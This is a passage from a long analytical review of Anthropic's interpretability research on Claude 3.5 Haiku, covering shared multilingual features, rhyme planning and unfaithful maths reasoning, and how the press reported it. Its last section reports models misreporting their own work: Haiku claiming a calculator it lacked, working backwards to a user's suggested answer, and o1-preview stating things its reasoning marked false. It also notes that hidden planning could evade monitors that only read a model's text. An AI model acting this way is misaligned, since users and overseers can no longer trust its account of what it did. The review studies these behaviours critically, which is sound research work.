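The claim that models think in a universal language has broader evidence than the other claims that spread from Anthropic's March 2025 papers. Lindsey and colleagues began with a single question, as they did elsewhere, but then measured how many features Claude 3.5 Haiku shares between languages on a varied set of paragraphs. No comparable measurement supports the claims about planning and lying.

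### The opposite of "small"

The researchers gave Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". The model completed it correctly in each language, for example with "grand" in French.

The three attribution graphs had the same overall structure. Features for smallness and opposites led to features that promote words for "large", and all of these features respond to text in many languages. In parallel, language-specific features detected the language of the prompt and helped select the English, French or Chinese word.

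Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. The researchers had already picked out those 27 features as multilingual, so the figure of 20 out of 27 does not measure how much of Haiku's processing the languages share.

To test the graphs, Lindsey and colleagues replaced one group of features at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, Haiku answered "little" in English, "minuscule" in French and a word for "tiny" in Chinese. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it answered "cold" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features that track the language turned the English answer into Chinese, the Chinese into French and the French into English. The researchers had to set the synonym features to six times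 their normal activity, a strength they call unnatural, but the heat features to only one and a half times.

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that the languages share a mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is neutral between them. A model that translated every question into English, answered it in English and translated the answer back could produce the same result.

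The graphs also leave out a central step, because the features for opposites seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing what the model attends to, and the method cannot show those changes.

Lindsey and colleagues found shared features for three more questions, about the colour of aubergines, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. These features made up at most 2.6% of the nodes in a graph, but between 10% and 58% of the paths went through them. That is a lot of influence for so few features, although at the low end 90% of the paths did not go through them.

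### How much translations share

To find out how common shared features are, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. At each layer of the model, they listed the features that were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, and calculated

overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in either version

Suppose an English paragraph activates 100 features at one layer and its French translation activates 80, with 30 active in both. Then 100 + 80 − 30 = 150 features are active in at least one of them, and the overlap is 30/150, or 20%. Some of that overlap comes from features that are active on almost any text, so the researchers also compared unrelated paragraphs. If an unrelated French paragraph activates 60 features and shares 10 with the English one, the overlap is 10/150, or about 7%. Only the overlap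 above that 7% can reflect shared meaning.

In Haiku, the overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers. Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, as expected, since the model reads and produces particular words there. The chart's axis labels stop at 0.3, so even at the peak, well under half of the features active in either version were active in both. The true figure may be higher, as with other counts of reused features.

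The measurement covers a defined set of texts, so it is closer to a prevalence claim than anything else in this case study. But it counts active features, and the drop from 20 to 10 in the first experiment shows that an active feature may have little effect on the answer. The count also depends on the text researchers use to train the features. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), training only on English poorly captures both what languages share and what is specific to one language.

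Lindsey and colleagues repeated the measurement on a smaller, 18-layer model, which shared fewer features across languages than Haiku. The difference between the two models was large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, but smaller for English and French. Anthropic reported in its post that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features, without saying for which languages. Perrigo then described a tendency that appears "as models get larger", and VentureBeat also generalized to models with more parameters. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two may differ in more than size.

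### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues also ask whether models think in English. They conclude that Haiku uses "genuinely multilingual features" but that English is the default output.

The evidence comes from the connections in the graphs. The multilingual features for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents. An answer in another language relies more on additional features that promote the word in that language. The features for an English quotation mark instead work mainly by suppressing other features that would have made the English word less likely.

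Anthropic's post doesn't mention that the model defaults to English. It describes a shared space where thinking can happen "before being translated into specific languages", which makes the languages sound equal.

### From "a mixture" to "universal"

The paper contains both a cautious and a bolder description of the result, and reporters also had the post's wording. Two more articles are useful for comparison: SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers reveal new findings on how LLMs ‘think’* (2025) and Fast Company's *What is AI thinking?*.

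| Text | Wording | Language-specific parts | Special role of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, summary | "a mixture of language-specific and abstract, language-independent circuits" | Yes | In the case study |
| Lindsey and colleagues, discussion | "in a sense", a "universal mental language" | Yes | In the case study |
| Anthropic | "sometimes", "a kind of universal 'language of thought'" | Only a final translation | No |
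| VentureBeat | "the same internal blueprint", "regardless of language" | Yes, by quoting the summary | No |
| Kahn | "seems to 'reason' in this conceptual space" | Only a final conversion | No |
| Perrigo | "a non-linguistic statistical space" | Yes | Yes |
| The Decoder | "a kind of language-independent internal representation" | Only a final translation | No |
| SiliconANGLE | some components "only understand one language" | Yes | No |
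| Fast Company | "think in universal concepts" | Yes, "LLMs do both" | No |

The words "in a sense" and "a kind of" mark the universal language as a metaphor, and "sometimes" limits how often the model uses it. None of the six articles keeps "sometimes" when reporting this finding, but four mention the language-specific parts.

The boldest phrases tend to appear where a hurried reader will see them. Perrigo's account, one of the fullest, comes under the subheading "Universal language". VentureBeat uses the phrase "universal language concept network" in a subheading and quotes the sentence about a mixture two paragraphs later. Fast Company puts "universal concepts" in its introductory lines and the correction that models do both much further down. It also calls the shared features "tokens", although "small" and "petit" have no token in common.

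Anthropic's evidence supports the claim that Haiku represents some concepts in a form common to English, French and Chinese, and uses them to produce answers. The word "sometimes" describes this fairly. Kahn's version, in which the model reasons in the shared space "and only then" converts the result, is too simple because features in the first few layers already track the language. The word "universal" has much less support, since three widely used languages cannot represent all languages.

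### English or a shared space?

A month before Anthropic's announcement, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argued in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. Gülen (2025) reported this for the technology site Dataconomy in *Do multilingual AI models think in English?*. A reader that spring could have read first that AI thinks in something like English and then that it thinks in no particular language. Lindsey and colleagues discuss the conflict in their paper, but none of the six articles in the table mentions the earlier study.

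Schut and colleagues examined four open models with a technique called the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at an intermediate layer into a word, as if that layer were the last. While Llama 3.1 70B was writing a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced the French words. Grammatical words such as "du" did not appear in English first.

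Each model generated 720 sentences, and the researchers counted the words whose English equivalents appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model trained on the most languages. Mandarin gives the clearest comparison because some Dutch, French and German words are spelled the same in English, so if the lens shows "water" during a Dutch sentence, the word could belong to either language.

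Schut and colleagues also tried to push the models towards a topic by adding a direction to their internal activity. Directions calculated from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. The researchers argue that if the concepts were universal, directions from every language should have worked about equally well. The swaps in Haiku can't be used to rebut this argument, because Lindsey and colleagues took the synonym and heat features only from English prompts.

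The logit lens is weaker evidence. It has to express every internal state as a word, so an abstract concept of water may come out as "water" simply because English dominated the training data. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes a view of this kind, in which the concepts lean towards English but the model does not translate. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a similar lens to an audio model using 948 clips. Although the inputs were English, 38.5% of the leading words were Chinese, which is unlikely to mean that the model translated the recordings into Chinese to understand them.

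A more direct way to find out whether shared concepts depend on English is to train a model without it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, did this with small 12-layer models and the same kind of feature-finding network that Anthropic used. They varied the share of English in the training data from 90% to 20%, and trained another model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They then scored how evenly each feature was active across *L* languages:

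score = −Σ *p* log *p* ÷ log *L*

where *p* is one language's share of the text samples that activate the feature, and the sum runs over all the languages. A feature that responds to a single language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all of them scores 1. With five languages, a feature that responds equally to two of them scores log 2 ÷ log 5, or 0.43.

The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, and the model trained without English followed the same curve. Languages can therefore share representations in the middle layers without any English in the training data. Harrasse and colleagues call this sharing "a fundamental architectural property", which is too strong for a result from a few small models, especially as their four-layer models did not show the curve. They accept that models trained mostly on English may still be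 biased towards English, so their result is compatible with that of Schut and colleagues, who studied models of that kind.

Other experiments support the idea that English is the default output. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran 1.26 million generations on models that included Qwen 3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Removing the internal signal for the language made the models fall back to English regardless of the prompt. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), interventions at a single layer put 76–97% of outputs into English, while interventions through sparse features left the rate at its normal 0–5%. The sparse-feature result fits poorly with the Haiku experiment, where swapping features did change the language, but the two experiments used different models and tools.

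Most of the evidence for shared concepts concerns single words and simple facts, but "thinking" suggests something more demanding. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), which traces how shared concepts emerge during training, limits its findings to a fairly simple task and warns that reasoning may work differently. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that AI agents given tasks in languages other than English often write their plans in English, and that they followed instructions to reason in the task's language less than 1% of the time. This finding is about text, however, and a model could write in English whatever its internal concepts were like.

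Later studies have also made "universal" harder to defend. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared 1,000 sentences in each of five languages inside Llama 3 8B. The languages converged towards the middle layers, but Japanese and Korean did not fully join the others. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight further languages. In all 32 comparisons, adding a second language changed the arrangement of English concepts more than changing the random starting point did. For example, the position of "wedding dress" between red and white can depend on which other language a model has learned. Perrigo had warned in 2025 that speakers of less common languages would have to live with concepts shaped by English and the cultures that speak it.

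## The claim that models plan ahead

Lindsey and colleagues showed in unusual detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku settled on possible rhymes before writing the line leading to them. They reported much less about how often it does this, and the company post and the headlines left out what little they did report. At least five groups have since looked for the same behaviour in other models, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

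### The carrot and the rabbit

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce this same couplet by improvising or by planning. If it improvises, it writes a sensible line word by word and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. If it plans, it picks a possible last word before it starts the line and then writes towards it.

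Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation, but when they traced "rabbit" back through the attribution graph, they found that an important part of the path ran through the line break, the token between the two lines. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" fed into features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". Both were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

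The researchers then tested the graph by changing features inside Haiku. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature from a different poem, Haiku wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed.

The suppression experiment is better evidence of planning than the injection, which adds something the model had not come up with. Suppression removes something that was already there, and since the ending changed, Haiku must have been using it.

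The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at different positions in the text, one at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. If the model were improvising, it would choose the final word just before writing it, so one would expect the intervention to work at that point instead.

If Haiku was planning to end the line with "rabbit", the plan should also have affected the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues computed another graph for the word "like" and found that the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Researchers now call this backward planning, because the model works back from the ending to the words that prepare for it. Forward planning only requires an early representation that later causes the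 ending.

### Half of the poems, 70% of the injections

Two figures in the paper extend the result beyond this one couplet, and they are easy to confuse.

One limit on the claim is in a footnote. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that Haiku may not always plan, or that it may have planned in the other poems too, but with words for which the replacement model has no feature. Such a plan would not appear in the graph even if it controlled the whole line.

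Depending on how many plans the method missed, Haiku planned in anywhere from about half of these poems to all of them. Even the lower figure assumes that Haiku used the features wherever they appeared. The range covers only the poems that the researchers examined, and they don't state in the footnote how many poems there were or how they chose them.

The other figure comes from an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" as Haiku completed a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about light on the path of a lone white rabbit. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" led to "Soft and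 slow like a timid hare". That line ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", so the feature may represent the idea of a rabbit as much as the word.

The 70% measures how often a planted plan steers Haiku, not how often Haiku makes a plan of its own. If a model planned in only 10 poems out of 100, researchers could still inject a word into all 100 and find it at the end of 70 lines, because the rest of the model responds to the feature regardless of where it came from. Conversely, a model that planned every line might resist most injections. So it would be wrong to report that Claude planned its rhymes in 70% of poems, and multiplying the two figures would not produce a meaningful number.

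Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Haiku's candidate words in chosen examples and checked whether the line changed. They do not report how often the line changes across poems drawn at random, which would be needed to find out how often Haiku plans.

### "Often", "will" and "secretly"

In the paper, the footnote that gives the rate as about half of the poems is attached to the sentence that uses "often." That word is fair for a rate of about half with an unknown number of missed cases.

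In its post, Anthropic wrote instead that Claude "will plan" what it says "many words ahead". "Will" can describe a habit, as in "she will talk for hours", or something that happens every time, and both are stronger than "often". The post leaves out both the half and the 70%. It does say in the next sentence that the evidence comes from poetry, and it concludes only that models "may" think on much longer horizons than one word. In its example, the "many words" are the six before "rabbit".

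VentureBeat wrote in the headline of *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* that AI "secretly plans ahead". "Secretly" is accurate in one sense, since the plan existed only in Haiku's internal activity, not in the text. But the word also suggests concealment, and the task of writing a couplet about a carrot involved nothing to conceal.

Planning is a serious worry because, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model that can make complex plans without writing them down could work towards a hidden goal unnoticed by anyone who monitors its text. They found little complex planning in the models they studied. Perrigo handled the wider issue better than the headline did, by asking how much further ahead such models might be able to plan and leaving the question open.

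### The line break in other models

Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on it. They have instead looked for the same mechanism in open models, whose internal activity anyone can examine and change.

Ma and Rui (2026) tested the largest of these models in *Where's the Plan?*, which covers 14 models from Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 families. The models range from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and the usual measure of its size. Ma and Rui asked separately whether the line break contains information about the coming rhyme and whether the model uses that information.

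To find the information, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the last word of the second line from the model's internal state at a single position. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. A probe at the line break did better than one at the first word of the new line, and its lead grew with the size of the model. In Gemma 3, the lead rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, the lead was clear in the largest model but not in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

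A probe can find information that the model never uses, so this evidence alone doesn't show that planning develops as models get larger. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run of a model into another. They took two prompts that differed in the word to rhyme with, such as "fright" and "fear", copied the state at the line break from one to the other, and checked which rhyme the model produced.

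In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui produced the copied state's rhyme in 63% of lines by copying the most effective single layer, and in 67% by copying all layers. In the other 13 models, including Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twice as large, copying all layers produced the new rhyme in no more than 7% of lines. When they instead copied the state at the last word of the first line, the rhyme changed in 75% of lines in Llama 3.1 70B and 76% in Qwen3 32B. These models apparently keep using information from the word they have to rhyme with, although the line break also holds that information.

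In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme also depends on the last word of the first line, but from around layer 30 it depends on the line break instead. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention layers. Sending the new rhyme through those five heads alone changed 57% of lines, nearly as many as replacing the whole state.

The 63% isn't directly comparable with Haiku's 70%, because Ma and Rui counted any word that rhymed in the new way, whereas Lindsey and colleagues counted only the injected word. The 63% also comes from just five pairs of prompts, on which the rate varied from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui add that their test doesn't show whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the line break or does so only when someone has inserted a new rhyme there. The same doubt applies to Haiku's 70%, though not to the result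 from suppressing "rabbit".

A group that included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already found something similar by other means. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, counting basic and instruction-tuned versions separately. For each pair of rhymes they calculated a direction in the model's internal activity:

direction = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the old rhyme)

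Each average came from 85 first lines with the same rhyme. The researchers then added the direction to the model's state at one position in a new first line and let the model write the second line. Adding it at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma 3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma 2 9B.

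*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four much smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and followed Anthropic's design more closely. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme at the line break, injected a feature for another word, and had the model write the whole next line. The experiment produced 8,640 lines, including comparison lines written without intervention.

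In Gemma 2 2B, the intervention had a strong effect, but at the wrong end of the line. The injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme stayed as it was. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where the poem called for a rhyme with "about". The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but that count included lines that began with the injected "around" and ended in "around" again or in "found". Among lines without the injected word, the number fell from 17 to zero.

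Jacopin also found that changing features just before the last word did redirect the rhyme in two of the models, and that changing random features also had most of its effect there. So an intervention that works at only one position is not in itself a sign of planning. Haiku's result is impressive because the effective position was a whole line away from the rhyme.

Jacopin may have used the wrong features, so the final experiment instead copied the model's entire state at the line break from one poem into another that differed only in the word to rhyme with. In Gemma 2 2B, 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without copying, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two states were measurably different, so the state at the line break contained information about the preceding word, but this information had no detectable influence on the rhyme.

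Jacopin calls the result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation" of the finding in Haiku. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these models improvise. Reviewers objected that failing to find a plan does not show that no plan exists, and Jacopin now reports only that the experiments did not recover the line-break mechanism.

### Writing towards the rhyme

The claim that models plan ahead has two parts. The first is that the model has information about the rhyme at the line break, and the second is that it uses this information to choose the words leading up to the ending. The first would not be much of a plan without the second, which is where later studies disagree more.

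In the earliest of them, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B Anthropic's own prompt, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it pointed to a later word and suppressing it early changed the next token, changed at least one word on the way to the later word, and made the later word disappear. No feature in the poem met all these conditions. The features that pointed to "habit" mattered only at the end, where cues from the sound and from the phrase "had to" seemed to combine.

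The same model passed the test on some programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which has the index 1 in Python. A feature for that "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and failed the task. So a model may improvise a poem but plan a line of code. Nainani and colleagues write that "Planning is not universal", and the comparison with Haiku can't support much more than that because it rests on one poem.

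Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen also worked on the Anthropic papers) studied Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first looked for plans of a single word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model must have "accountant" ready when it selects "a" or "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably produced "an". It had features for "accountant" that were active before it produced the article, and when the researchers switched such features off, the models did worse on the examples that needed "an".

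Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines of couplets to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote a rhyming second line for about 60% of them. The researchers then suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different sound. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the researchers' definition of forward planning.

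To look for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines the models had written under this steering, and had the models finish the lines again with the steering still on. If the models had chosen the earlier words to set up the new rhyme, they should have produced that rhyme more often after these lines than after the original ones, but they produced it equally often after both. With the steering off, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even after lines they had supposedly written for the new one.

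The graphs suggest that the larger Qwen3 models still rhyme despite writing most of the line with little planning. Near the end, features that signal that the line of verse is about to end cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific word appeared slightly in advance, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion model.

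Maar and colleagues got a more positive result with a different test. They took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed "trick" and the entire first line, and had the same model predict the missing word. The prompt no longer showed that the line came from a poem, so if the model still chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely. This happened in every model, including those with 1 billion parameters. Lines written under steering predicted the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines predicted theirs.

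Part of this effect could come from the poem's subject. Lines that end in "light" or "night" tend to be about light and darkness, so a direction averaged over such lines may encode their subject as well as their sound. One of the steered lines reads "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most readers could guess the last word from "bathed in a golden", so the model might not have needed to plan it.

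### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Does the rhyme depend on the line break? | Do the words in between prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | No sign, in one poem | No sign, in one poem |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1–32 billion parameters | Clearly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Yes, to some extent in all |
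| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6–14 billion | Not tested separately | Very little |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6–70 billion | Only in Gemma 3 27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6–2.6 billion | No | Not tested |

The studies' findings about the line break agree wherever they overlap. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how each group defines planning. Maar and colleagues write that "implicit planning is a universal mechanism", partly because steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. But the model has to rhyme with that word, so steering there will affect any model that looks back at it, even one that doesn't choose a rhyme until the end of the line. Ma and Rui observed the same effect and described these models as relying on the earlier word throughout, which seems the more careful reading.

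The disagreement about the words in between is harder to explain, because both groups tested Qwen3 models and compared steered lines with ordinary ones. The most likely reason is that Maar and colleagues used a more sensitive test. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, so the model could get the rhyme from them whatever line it was finishing, and a small contribution from the words in between would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words in between could indicate the rhyme. Both results would make sense if the rhyme slightly influences which words the models choose before it, a much weaker effect than in Haiku, which chose a comparison in order to reach "rabbit".

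Size explains some of the remaining differences. Jacopin's models are all small, and Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in larger models, as did Hanna and Ameisen. But size can't explain all of them, because Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, while the larger Gemma 3 12B and the far larger Llama 3.1 70B do not. Something in a model's design or training must also matter, but Ma and Rui do not identify it.

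The results also depend on the tools. Jacopin ran the same intervention with several sets of features, and its effect varied by a factor of more than a million. In one model, replacing a single injected feature raised the target word's probability from 3.5 times its normal value to 33,860 times, which was still less than 1%. The best strength for the intervention also varied from case to case, and Lindsey and colleagues do not report the strength they used in their poetry experiments. A failed injection may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong feature or strength. Patching avoids this problem because it copies the whole state, so its negative results are the most convincing. However, it cannot show whether the model has chosen a particular word or is only keeping track of a sound.

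None of this counts against the original experiment, in which Haiku represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line, and the line depended on that representation. The later studies concern how far this result generalizes. They support the fairly modest claim that some language models prepare a rhyme before they start the line, while others find it by looking back at the previous line. Apart from Haiku, the best example of planning is Gemma 3 27B, where the rhyme depends on the line break and the words in between point towards it, though the evidence is mostly about rhyme sounds rather than chosen words.

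Planning over a word or two, as in "an accountant", seems to be more common in larger models, so Batson's guess that planning happens "all over the place" may be right for short stretches of text. For whole lines of verse, results from the open models tested so far mostly suggest that planning is not so widespread. "AI plans ahead" is too broad a claim for these results, and even "Claude plans ahead when it writes poetry" should include "sometimes" and specify the model version.

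## The claim that models lie about their maths

The claim that models lie about their maths combines three different kinds of mismatch between what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote and its attribution graphs. The model wrongly explained how it had reached a correct sum, reported a calculation that it apparently never made, and worked backwards from an answer that a user had suggested. Calling any of these a lie implies that Haiku intended to deceive, which the experiments did not test.

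### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as near 92 by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60". The other found the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9 and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

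To check that the paths were separate, the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku then output 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the output was 91, so the team warns against reading much into the exact numbers.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is partly right, since Haiku did combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph showed an estimate of the whole sum where Haiku had described carrying the 1. The researchers also computed a graph for the answer as it appeared in this conversation and found the same features, so the change of format does not explain the mismatch.

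The researchers traced how the model computed its answer, but not how it produced its explanation. In their account, the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do sums by a separate process that gives it no description of its own method. This is plausible, but a graph of the answer can't confirm it. Anthropic is more careful in its company post than in the paper, writing only that the mismatch between the model's explanation and its method "may reflect" the difference between the two kinds of learning.

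### An invented calculation and a suggested answer

The other two findings concern reasoning that Haiku wrote out while working towards an answer. As a control, Lindsey and colleagues used a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The graph confirmed that Haiku did compute the square root of 64 to get its answer. The method can therefore provide evidence for a model's written reasoning as well as against it.

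A harder problem required cos(23423), which Haiku claimed to have worked out with a calculator. That claim is false because Haiku had no calculator. It is less certain that Haiku simply guessed, since the graph showed no calculation but the method might have missed something. The researchers suggest, for example, that Haiku could favour certain digits because it has learned that cosines tend to lie close to 1 or −1.

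In the third case, the user asked Haiku to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. According to the graph, Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the start of its value for the cosine. Multiplying by 5 then led back to the user's answer.

The evidence is better here than for the invented calculation. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. In the square-root problem, they also varied a suggested answer, but Haiku always reached the correct result, despite some second-guessing. A hint probably corrupts Haiku's reasoning only when Haiku can't solve the problem without it, although two problems are too few to be sure.

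| Task | What Haiku wrote | What the graph showed | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | It carried the 1 | An estimate combined with a last digit | Mistaken explanation |
| √0.64 | It used the square root of 64 | The same step | Faithful reasoning |
| cos(23423) | It used a calculator | No calculation | "Bullshitting" |
| cos(23423) × 5, with 4 suggested | It found the cosine, then multiplied by 5 | It divided 4 by 5 | "Motivated reasoning" |

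Lindsey and colleagues contrast "an example" of faithful reasoning with "two examples" of unfaithful reasoning. They call the set-up "somewhat artificial" and say they began with a clear guess about the result, which an auditor looking for unknown problems would not have. They present the work as a proof of concept that their method can "in some instances" detect misleading reasoning.

### Error, bullshitting and lying

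Lying usually means saying something one believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Showing that Haiku lied would require evidence that it represented the truth while writing something else, and that it did so to mislead.

Haiku's explanation of the sum does not come close to a lie, because nothing suggests that Haiku could describe its real method and chose not to. People often can't explain how they calculate either. On a forum that reposted PC Gamer's article about the research, one reader described a bricklayer in the family who can work out the materials for a job in his head but used to find it difficult to explain how. People would not call him a liar if he gave a textbook account of his arithmetic. Other readers said they add numbers much as Haiku does.

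Written reasoning can also be unfaithful because of a mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. The correction makes the answer right, but the written steps don't show how the model got 13.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the cosine example as "bullshitting" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who applied the term to speech that is indifferent to the truth. Unlike a liar, a bullshitter doesn't have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. The term fits better than "lie", because Haiku apparently had no true value to hide. But indifference is also an attitude, and the graph does not show one. If Haiku did favour the likelier digits, it was not completely indifferent. The calculator sentence is a harder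 case, since a model could well represent the fact that it has no calculator. The researchers don't report looking for such a representation.

The researchers call the third case "motivated reasoning", meaning that Haiku tailored its steps to reach the suggested answer. This is the closest of the three to deception, because the written steps conceal where the answer came from, but people who reason this way often convince themselves as well. The graph couldn't show why Haiku used the hint. The researchers only conjecture that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may have played a part.

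There is a reasonable case for using "lie" more loosely. A false statement about a calculator misleads the user just as badly whether or not there was any intent to mislead, and people already say that photographs and statistics lie. Requiring proof of intent might also mean that nobody could accuse a model of lying, however badly it behaved.

Other models have come closer to meeting the strict definition of lying. *Openai o1 model research safety alignment*, an article on OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, reports that in about 0.38% of cases the model gave information that its own chain of thought indicated was probably false, such as made-up references. This is at least some evidence that what a model tells the user can differ from what it represents as true.

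An example from mathematics is more ambiguous. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for illogical steps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every *n* for which 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has solutions in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its reasoning contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the deduction obviously invalid.

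Slips like this tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers had models attempt the affected problems again, illogical shortcuts appeared in 65% of attempts, against a baseline of 18.8%. Arcuschin and colleagues take the models' later judgements to suggest that the models were aware of the errors. But a model may recognise an error afterwards without having known about it at the time, as a person can when rereading their own argument.

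"Lie" is therefore defensible as a loose word for a particular false statement, such as the one about the calculator. It doesn't fit the example of the sum well, and readers of a report about research are likely to take it as a finding about intent.

### How the coverage ran the cases together

The wording of Anthropic's post suggests that Claude lies, although Anthropic never writes this directly. It refers to "fake reasoning" and says that the team could "catch it in the act", but it also writes that Claude does this "on occasion".

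In *Fortune*, Kahn wrote that the model is "capable of lying" about its reasoning to please a user. "Capable of" fairly reports an existence claim, but "lying" implies an intention that nobody tested, and the reference to pleasing a user presents the conjecture about sycophancy as a motive. Kahn also says the hint was about how to solve the problem, when it was a suggested answer.

Kahn's next paragraph contains the mistake about "an easier question" described earlier. Besides the sum, the mistake may also have come from a caption in the post that contrasts "an easier versus a harder question", where the easier one is the square root. If Kahn mixed up the two questions, he attached the finding to the one problem where Haiku's reasoning was faithful.

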